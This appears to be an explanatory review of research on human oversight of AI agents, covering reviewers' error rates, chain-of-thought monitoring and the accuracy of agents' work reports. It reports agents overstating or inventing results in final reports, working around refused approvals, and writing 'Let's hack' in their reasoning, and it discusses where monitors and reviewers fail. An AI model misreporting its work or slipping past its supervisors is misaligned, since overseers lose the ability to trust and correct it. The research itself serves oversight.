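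People supervising an agent can approve the actions that approval requests are supposed to stop. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. An agent told "do not open my password file" could still look for the password elsewhere, which "do nothing that needs my password" would rule out.

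*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing control between a person and an agent, with 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible.

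Participants' comments suggested that people needed both the right controls and to recognise, while the agent was still working, when their judgement was needed. An agent that pauses only before a payment and shows what it is about to buy may therefore give its supervisor a better chance of catching a mistake than one that asks for approval at every click.

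## Reviewing the record of a finished run

Many people give an agent a task, do something else and check the work once it is finished. They don't have to stop mistakes as they happen, and they can read the record as slowly as they like. But the record is often long, and much of it is irrelevant to whether the result is right.

### What the reviewer is given

Magentic-UI, a system that lets an agent use a web browser and write code, leaves a typical record:

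- The plan sets out the steps the agent proposed at the start.
- The step log describes each action and the agent's stated reason for it.
- Screenshots show the browser at regular intervals.
- Summaries condense groups of steps, and a final one covers the whole run.
- The result is whatever the user asked for, such as an answer, a file or a full shopping basket.

Someone reviewing a coding agent also gets the changed lines of code and usually some test results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that, across a large collection of coding sessions, an agent's final message referred to only about one action in eleven. A reviewer who wants to know about the rest has to open the log.

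Most of the log is little help to someone trying to trace or check the agent's answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps needed for this in 96 runs of web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A list of links to the pages the agent visited is shorter, but it can omit important details, such as the settings the agent used on a page. If the agent sorted apartments by price and filtered them by location, the link may open the same page without either setting.

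Reviewers take shortcuts. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they reviewed the plan instead of the work. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and many skimmed. Developers also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Several practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

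These shortcuts save time and do little harm in a prototype that nobody depends on. Some of the same developers read every line when other people's software relied on the code.

### Errors that people let through

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch errors in practice, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, and in five of ten to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site.

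The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

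A reviewer can read the log and still be misled. With the wrong pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

These failure rates depend on both the person and the agent, so they do not measure reviewing alone. Some people noticed a problem but did not correct it. One knew that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The right answer also depended partly on what the person wanted, because the aquarium charged different prices on different days and people disagreed about which to use.

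### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people only to judge whether a finished run had produced a correct answer. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. The researchers prepared three kinds of display by hand and kept the full record available beside each one. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary linked parts of a written explanation to screenshots. A checklist gave the requirements for a correct answer, then the assumptions the agent had made.

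| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The checklist looks best, but the comparison is rough. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks given with the flowchart may have been harder. The percentages correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. People also spent the most time with the checklist.

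When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Others were reassured because the display showed evidence for everything they could think of.

Failed runs can also look reasonable. An agent might open the aquarium's price list, note the adult price, look for the youth price and multiply by four visits, as a sensible person would, but its answer is still wrong if it guessed one of the prices. Suppose that 95% of correct runs and 80% of wrong ones look reasonable. If a reviewer initially gives the answer a 50% chance of being correct, seeing a reasonable process should raise that only to 54%. Seeing an unreasonable process is much more informative, because it should lower the chance to 20%.

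Looking at the process is a fairly good way to find a missing step but a poor way to confirm that the agent did each step properly. One participant rightly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, as the task required. Another pointed out that the flowchart could reveal an error only if an overall assumption was wrong.

Comparing the agent's approach with one's own has a similar weakness. A participant said they would double-check if the agent took a different path from their own. This catches odd behaviour but misses anything that both the agent and the reviewer would overlook. A participant also complained that citations led them along the agent's path, so they could check the sources it had used but not the ones it had missed. An orderly process can impress a reviewer much as good grammar does, which is another case of fluency bias.

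Hiding the process is not a good solution. People using the checklist went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. Some found the checklist hard to follow because it didn't show the order in which the agent had found the facts. On average, participants ranked the full record as the most useful for checking an answer but the least pleasant to use.

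### Displays that raise confidence more than accuracy

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record. Reviewers could click on a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant the record contradicted it. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes for each.

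The last column of the table gives Hedges' g, which expresses a difference relative to how much the results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary record | New display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
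| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7 when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new display saved a useful amount of time when people found an error, but very little overall. Accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came from people rejecting two fewer right answers. They found 13 of the 24 errors with either display.

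Their confidence was a poor guide to which errors they had missed. With the ordinary record, they were about equally confident after finding an error and after missing one. With the new display, they were more confident after missing an error (4.8) than after finding one (4.2).

The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers had marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record indicated that it was, even if it wasn't. A tick reflected the agent's claim, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for an independent check.

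The study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The plausible range for the time saved on errors includes zero, and the range for the change in confidence after a missed error only just excludes it. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, a tool that picks out the important web pages from a run and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place. They asked 14 people to check eight answers, four of them wrong, and correct any mistakes.

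People took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with HANSEL, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary log and links. They were also more confident, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8. Their accuracy was 82% compared with 75%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the agent had been wrong, people submitted the right answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL, compared with 17 without it. Some people started their own investigation from the evidence pages, while others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer.

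A better display can raise accuracy on some questions. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, drew the steps of a coding agent as a branching tree and compared it with a text log. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. They got 76% right with the log and 95% with the tree, which also took them less than half as long. But reviewers who are asked where an error occurred already know that there is one. People who open the record of an apparently successful run have to think of the question themselves, and a clearer picture of the steps may not help them with that.

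It is hard to say how these results would carry over to ordinary work. Participants judged tasks someone else had chosen, so they may have missed things they would have noticed in their own work. But they knew their job was to check, and half of the answers were wrong. The runs also came from older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the studies of Magentic-UI. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so reviewers will see errors less often and may have less reason to look for them.

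### One defect from inspection to hand-over

Silent defects are easy to study in computer code because researchers can plant one and know exactly what would reveal it. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks, such as billing members and combining class timetables. A coding agent wrote each program. For each person, two programs were correct, two failed the checks provided, and two passed the checks but contained a silent defect. People could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

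The billing program was supposed to calculate each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds, and ignoring cancelled charges. The faulty version treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them too.

A reviewer who runs the checks sees them pass. The example supplied with the task may work too. They can ask the agent to check its code, but such a general request will not necessarily bring the problem to light. Suppose they then try some examples of their own:

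| Example | Correct total | Total from the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of 40 and 20, both approved | 60 | 60 |
| Approved charge of 40, cancelled charge of 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved charge of 40, refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

Only the third example reveals the defect. Even then, the reviewer has to know that the total should be zero, notice that it isn't, correct the program and run it again before handing it over. A reviewer who stops after the second example will hand over a program that overstates what members owe, and will have some reason to feel careful, because they tested more than anyone required. Reading the relevant line of code would also have revealed the defect, if they understood it.

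Nine of the 12 people who received this defect resolved it. Only one of 12 resolved the defect in the timetable program, which merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended. Testing could expose it only if someone thought to try back-to-back classes. Across all six tasks, people resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how many errors programmers catch in general.

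### Not looking, looking in the wrong place and misreading

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each of the 43 defects they failed to resolve:

| What happened | Defects |
|---|---|
| Not looking: people relied on the provided checks alone | 6 |
| Looking in the wrong place: they did only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Looking in the wrong place: they tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
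| Misreading: they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

People had done some extra checking in all but six cases, so reminding them to check would have addressed only a small part of the problem. In 28 cases, they had checked in the wrong place. They were much better at recognising a defect once they had produced evidence of it, and did so in 30 of 35 such cases. Those who thought of the right test may have been better programmers, so giving everyone the same evidence might not work quite as well. Still, given these figures, it seems worth asking reviewers which requirement nobody has tested yet. One participant, without prompting, noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the program was supposed to treat them alike. The participant's own test then failed.

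Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their programs had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to the defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, many people reviewing web agents also missed an error because they were checking other parts of the run, such as the arithmetic or whether the screenshots matched the text. These are easy to check because the answer is clear. But the total can be wrong even when the multiplication is correct, because the agent may have guessed the price.

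### Confidence, time and recent failures

The programmers rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they handed over unresolved (79%). In the first three tasks, their average confidence was 4.3 when they had resolved a silent defect and 4.1 when they had not. Seeing their results did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate. A manager therefore learns very little when a programmer says they are sure the work is correct.

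Asking people how thoroughly they checked may help more, but only if each answer is compared with that person's usual answer. On average, people rated their thoroughness 4.1 for the silent defects they resolved and 3.5 for the others. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference may be time spent fixing the defect and testing the new version. More time also wouldn't necessarily have revealed the missed defects, since someone can spend ten minutes rerunning an example that will never fail. Success was also related to programming skill, but not to experience with AI agents. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

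A visible failure may make people check the next task better. When a silent defect came immediately after a program that had failed its checks, people resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When they had received one correct program in between, they resolved it in only 1 of 11 (9%). A single success may have undone the effect of the warning, which would fit the research on complacency. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and detection was about the same overall whether the visible failure came before or after the silent defect. The result is worth testing in a larger experiment before planning reviews around recent failures.

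### Whether the evidence was there to find

A reviewer can only be expected to catch an error that left some sign in the record. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering questions with the help of tools. In 68 of the runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One such agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

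A person would not necessarily have caught 72% of the errors. A language model read the runs for this study, with instructions to look for the origin of a known failure, and no people repeated the full analysis. In the 88 runs where earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand, the model placed the origin within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. A reviewer who has five minutes to read a long log and doesn't know whether anything went wrong has a much harder task.

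The same 88 runs may help explain why a faulty process so often looks reasonable. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through, for example as a wrong assumption in the plan, and later steps can follow sensibly from such an assumption. A reviewer who starts with the final answer and works back through the last few steps may find nothing odd, so it is probably better to check the early assumptions and facts first.

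The final answer in a record may not come from the steps recorded there. In one set of 58 runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26, and in 25 of these the testing software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The researchers found these cases with a simple text search, so the finding does not depend on a language model's judgement. Anyone who accepted one of those answers because the agents' steps looked sensible would have been relying on steps that did not produce it.

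In the other 27 of the 95 failed runs, the language model found nothing in the record that contradicted the error before the failure. Reading the log more carefully might not have helped a reviewer in those runs. They would have had to look outside the log, for instance by checking a price on the official website, just as the programmers had to try a refund that the tests didn't include.

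## Reading the agent's own account of its work

An observer has to infer what a robot arm is doing from its movement. A language-model agent also describes its work in its plan, its final report and often in reasoning text written before it acts. The same model that chose the actions writes all three, so if it wrongly assumed that the family visiting the aquarium lived outside Washington State, its report will probably rely on that assumption too. A report that matches the work is therefore not independent evidence that the work is correct.

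The log differs from the agent's own account because the software that runs the agent records each command as the agent issues it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that researchers studying trust in automation assumed a designer had chosen what the operator would see. Now the supervised system writes much of what the operator sees.

### Which sentence mattered

Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, sounds like a person thinking aloud, and readers easily take it for deliberation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in such a text affect a later one.

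They measured this by removing one sentence and having the model write the later sentence again. If M is the model, q is the question and s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences, then sentence s_c influences a later sentence s_t when

M(q, all sentences before s_t) ≉ M(q, all sentences before s_t except s_c),

where ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable next word, so chance could not cause a difference. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

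Researchers made 50 questions from the reasoning texts of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 easy school maths problems. Each question had a marked target sentence and four marked earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick out that sentence. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if the correct sentence were missing.

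One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the four options:

- A: James is doing sprints.
- B: He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each is 60 metres.
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, though a reader might well choose B because it is the only option that contains the number 60. Without C, the model began its next sentence "So first, maybe I should find" instead of stating the length of a sprint, even though C looks like filler. The model didn't need B to find the distance, which was also in the original question.

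Readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reader scored 48%, and readers who took longer over a question did no better on it. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Readers therefore shared an idea of how the text worked, and it was usually wrong. They scored 21% on the Qwen-3 texts, which is worse than guessing, and 38% on the DeepSeek-R1 texts. With only about 25 questions for each model, the choice of questions may partly explain that difference.

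### What the result does not rule out

The test measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer. In one question, James runs 540 metres a week whether or not the model first lists the facts in order. In another, removing a sentence changed the target sentence from dividing 16 by 4 to taking 0.25 of 16, which is the same calculation. The test also has no human comparison, because nobody can delete one sentence from a person's thinking and have them continue afresh. Readers might do just as badly with notes written by people.

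Most supervisors also want to know something different, such as whether the agent guessed the youth price in the aquarium task. If the reasoning text contains "I can't find the youth price, so I'll estimate it", the reviewer has found the problem and doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led to that one. Levy and colleagues show that people shouldn't trust their impression of how a model got from one sentence to the next, but they didn't test whether people can spot a stated aim or error.

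*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) supports keeping these questions apart, because it shows that detecting a behaviour and understanding its cause do not always go together. In one of its studies, a monitor (a program that checks a model's behaviour) correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In another, researchers found internal signs that a model represented a security flaw and that this affected its output, yet a monitor did no better than always giving the most common answer.

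### The case for reading it

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case for reading a model's reasoning text. Their main argument is that some of the reasoning on a hard task must pass through the text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing the next word. To do a longer calculation, a transformer has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, which is useful but less dependable. In earlier experiments, misbehaving models wrote things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

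By this argument, easy sums are a poor test of what reasoning text can show, because a model may need little of the text to solve them. But Korbak and colleagues accept that the text may leave out the important part of the reasoning even when the task is hard. They also warn that finding no signs of misbehaviour in the text is not strong evidence of safety.

The research organisation METR tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), building on Anthropic's experiments on whether people can trust models' written reasoning. The researchers gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. A model that answered correctly must have used the clue, so the researchers could check whether its written reasoning revealed that it had. Some clues were simple, and others took several steps to decipher.

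Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing out the steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. Models often failed to mention simple clues, but a detector that read the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue, still identified 99.3% of the runs that used one. Presumably it helps that the answer to a very hard problem appears without any working.

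The detector was a language model, so the result does not show how well people would do. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the model it was checking had solved the problem honestly. If that model used a clue in 100 of 10,000 runs, the detector would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 honest runs, so only about one in five flagged runs would be a real case.

A model's reasoning text can reveal influences that its answer omits, but not all of them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints. When the reasoning text acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer shown to the user left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of cases, neither acknowledged it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that reasoning text often differs from the process that produced the answer, and found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers nonetheless treated such text as a way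 to interpret a model.

A text can also be easy to follow and still misdescribe what happened. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output. It treats whether the model actually reasoned that way as a separate question.

This evidence may also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) was somewhat reassuring, because it is hard for a model to hide anything in reasoning text it can't control. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase this control. Better base models could also do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI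 calls its measures imperfect, but expects reasoning text to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Many users never see the agent's full reasoning and have to rely on its final report. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had stored summaries.

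### What a final report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They split each final report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated

omission = 1 − (number of actions that a claim refers to) / (number of actions in the log).

Suppose an agent reads six files, makes three edits, runs the tests twice and saves the result, for a total of 12 actions. It reports that it corrected the refund calculation, ran the tests and saved the change. Those three claims match three actions, so omission is 1 − 3/12, or 0.75.

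In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, meaning the reports covered about one action in eleven. Much of this is because the sessions were long and the reports short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, omission in a session with those figures is at least 0.93, however honest and careful the report is.

The omission score also gives every action equal weight. Readers don't need to know about the six files the agent read, but they do need to know if one of the unmentioned edits deleted a test that kept failing. A report that mentioned the deleted test instead of the saved change would have the same score but be much more useful.

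Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They had a language model, rather than a person, read the report and list the kinds of action it implied, such as reading, editing or running a program. They then compared this list with the log using an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrongly added actions. The score averaged 0.20 out of 1, which is the basis for the claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log.

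Length explains much of this result too. A reader who correctly lists four actions out of 59 scores only 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. The model was also told not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, so a programmer who knows that agents read files before editing them might reconstruct more.

A sparse report barely predicted whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

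In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what a supervisor needs. They generated 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, including questions about failures, decisions and remaining risks, and had a language model answer them from different parts of the record. The model scored 52.0% with the agent's reports, 73.6% with everything displayed in the terminal window and 92.7% with the full record. In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the model still scored about 35 points lower with the reports than with the full record. In one task, the agent had discovered that changing a password could cause a server error for some users on another device, but it did not explain in its progress reports when this would happen.

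Human annotators attributed more than half of the gap to things that the reports mentioned in too little detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program, but readers could not tell from it which two test scripts the agent had written or what each was for. Adding more brief mentions to reports made no measurable difference. Rewriting reports at about the same length, with access to the full record, raised scores by about eight points, so brevity is only part of the problem.

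### Why omission is not deception

Every useful summary leaves things out. An observer needs some reason to think the agent left a fact out to create a false belief before calling the omission deceptive. The share of actions missing from a report can't provide that reason, since it is high for almost every report.

Xu and colleagues also asked a copy of the agent their questions directly, and it answered 93.6% of them correctly. This suggests that the agent could have supplied most of the missing information if asked. But an agent may answer neutral test questions openly and still conceal a failure that would lose it approval. To test for concealment, as with other claims about intent, an observer would have to check whether the agent still omits the failure when it no longer affects the score.

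But an innocent omission can mislead just as badly. "The tests pass" may be true even though the agent deleted the test that failed. The supervisor could ask whether the agent deleted any tests, but only if they think to.

### Reports that return to the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had planned. The researchers asked whether the final report then resembled the plan or the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types and calculated

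repair = (share of the report that matches the plan) − (share of the report that matches the log).

The matching actions must come in the same order, but other actions may come between them. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits several files but never runs anything. If it then reports that it did all three, the whole report matches the plan but only two-thirds of it matches the log. Repair is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

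Across 2,327 sessions, median repair was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But repair rose as the work departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log slightly better when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and to match the plan better when the agent had largely abandoned it.

Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers measured it. Both calculations use the same log, so if the software misclassifies a test run, the plan and the report will both seem to depart from the log. The researchers found that the lengths of the three sequences explained little of the effect, but they did not rule out this kind of error. Their six broad action types also can't distinguish editing the right file from editing the wrong one.

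If the drift is real, it can mislead developers who review the plan instead of the work. They may find that the summary matches the plan and conclude that the agent did what it proposed. The researchers say that their result does not show intent. A model may just use its plan as an outline for the summary.

### Claims that go beyond the work

The drift measure compares sequences of actions, so it can't show whether a particular claim is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to check this by having a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. The model accepted 67% of the 99 claims they also judged by hand, but they found support for only 36%, and their judgments agreed with the model's little more than chance would produce. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

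In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) manually checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. The developers in this collection had chosen to publish their sessions, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

A separate set contained 339 problem claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Most of these reports described some real work. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt.

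In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers had corrected or objected to an agent. Inaccurate reports played a part in 23% of them. That share grew over time, even as the episodes became less frequent. But the growth was not statistically reliable within either command-line or code-editor sessions alone. Inaccurate reports were more common in command-line sessions, which made up more of the later data, so this shift may account for some of the growth.

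Agents should not be rewarded only for avoiding false claims, because they could do that by leaving out useful information. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported adding a tooltip in seven places when it had missed one. It could have avoided the error by not mentioning tooltips, but then the user would not have been told where it had added them. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the task, and comparing it with both an overstated version and an overly cautious one.

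### What to take from the report and what to look up

An agent's report is a good guide to what the agent presents as its result and where to start checking, but readers need the log to establish what it did.

| In the report | What a reader can take from it | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| "I corrected the billing file" | Where to look first | The edit itself, and edits to other files |
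| "All tests pass" | The agent is presenting the work as tested | A test run after the last edit, with its full output |
| "The fix is live" | Where the fix should be | Which version went live, and when |
| "The crash came from the audio settings" | A possible cause | A test that rules out other causes |
| Nothing about problems | Very little | Failed commands, abandoned attempts and deleted tests |

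The second row matters because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. An agent's admission that something is unfinished probably deserves more trust than a claim of success, since most of the errors Yang and colleagues found made the work sound better than it was.

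## Measuring observers' errors and correcting for them

Anyone who relies on people to judge an agent can find out how often those people are wrong, by giving them runs whose correctness is already known. There are five steps:

1. Collect runs that someone has checked thoroughly, including some with real errors.
2. Plant further errors in copies of the correct runs.
3. Show observers a mixture, and ask for a judgement and a confidence rating on each run.
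4. Count how many errors they catch and how many correct runs they reject.
5. Use those rates to decide how much to rely on their approval in ordinary work.

### Building a test with known answers

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plant errors in an agent's runs. The researchers take a good run and alter one step, usually in the middle, by adding an error such as a flaw in the reasoning, a wrong setting for a tool or a pointless loop. A language model then writes the rest of the run so that it follows from the altered step. The researchers know where the error is because they chose the step. People who reviewed 500 of these runs agreed with the labelled error type 96.2% of the time and with the labelled location 94.5% of the time.

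Some labels will therefore be wrong, and any planted error that nearly everyone misses is worth rechecking. The supposedly correct runs need the same care, because an observer who finds a real error in one of them will be marked wrong.

Planted errors should also resemble the ones that matter in practice, because some defects, like the one in the billing program, are far easier to find than others. Making a right and a wrong version of each task and showing them to different people also helps, because otherwise a hard task can be mistaken for a bad display.

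A test in which half the runs are wrong gives the most information per planted error, but it makes people more alert to errors. Mixing planted errors into the ordinary queue is more realistic, but someone has to remove them before anyone acts on them. With either method, 23 planted errors leave the estimated detection rate uncertain by about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 95 errors, and more if the same few people judge them all.

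### Separating sensitivity from caution

One group of observers can score higher than another because they are better at telling wrong runs from right ones, or because they are more willing to call a run wrong. Signal detection theory, a long-established method in psychology, separates the two.

Suppose that every run arouses some suspicion in a reviewer. Wrong runs arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer flags a run when their suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong runs and for right ones, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag anything, and one with a negative c flags readily. The formulas are

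d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where H is the share of wrong runs that the reviewer flags (hits) and F is the share of right runs that they flag (false alarms). The function z turns a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

A share of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones.

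In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of three displays, for example, people using the flowchart flagged 9 of 23 wrong answers, so the corrected H is 9.5/24, or 0.396. They also flagged 1 of 12 right answers, so the corrected F is 1.5/13, or 0.115. The z values are −0.264 and −1.198, which gives a d′ of 0.93 and a c of 0.73.

| Display | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c |
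|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 | 2.14 | 0.70 |

d′ is almost the same for the flowchart and the cited summary, although people were right 57% of the time with the flowchart and 63% with the summary. With the summary, people were less ready to accept answers of either kind, which raised their accuracy because two-thirds of the answers in the test were wrong. If only one answer in 20 were wrong, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would be right about 86% of the time with the flowchart and 79% with the summary. Only the checklist seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

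These figures only illustrate the method. Each display came with its own three tasks, only one of which showed a right answer, so all 12 judgements of right answers for a display concern the same run. If one person had rejected the right answer shown with the checklist, the checklist's d′ would have been 1.57 instead of 2.14. The difference in c between the flowchart and the summary is also smaller than its standard error. People could also answer "insufficient information", which doesn't fit naturally into a two-way test of sensitivity, and the researchers decided afterwards for which tasks this counted as correct.

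### Deciding how far to rely on a verdict

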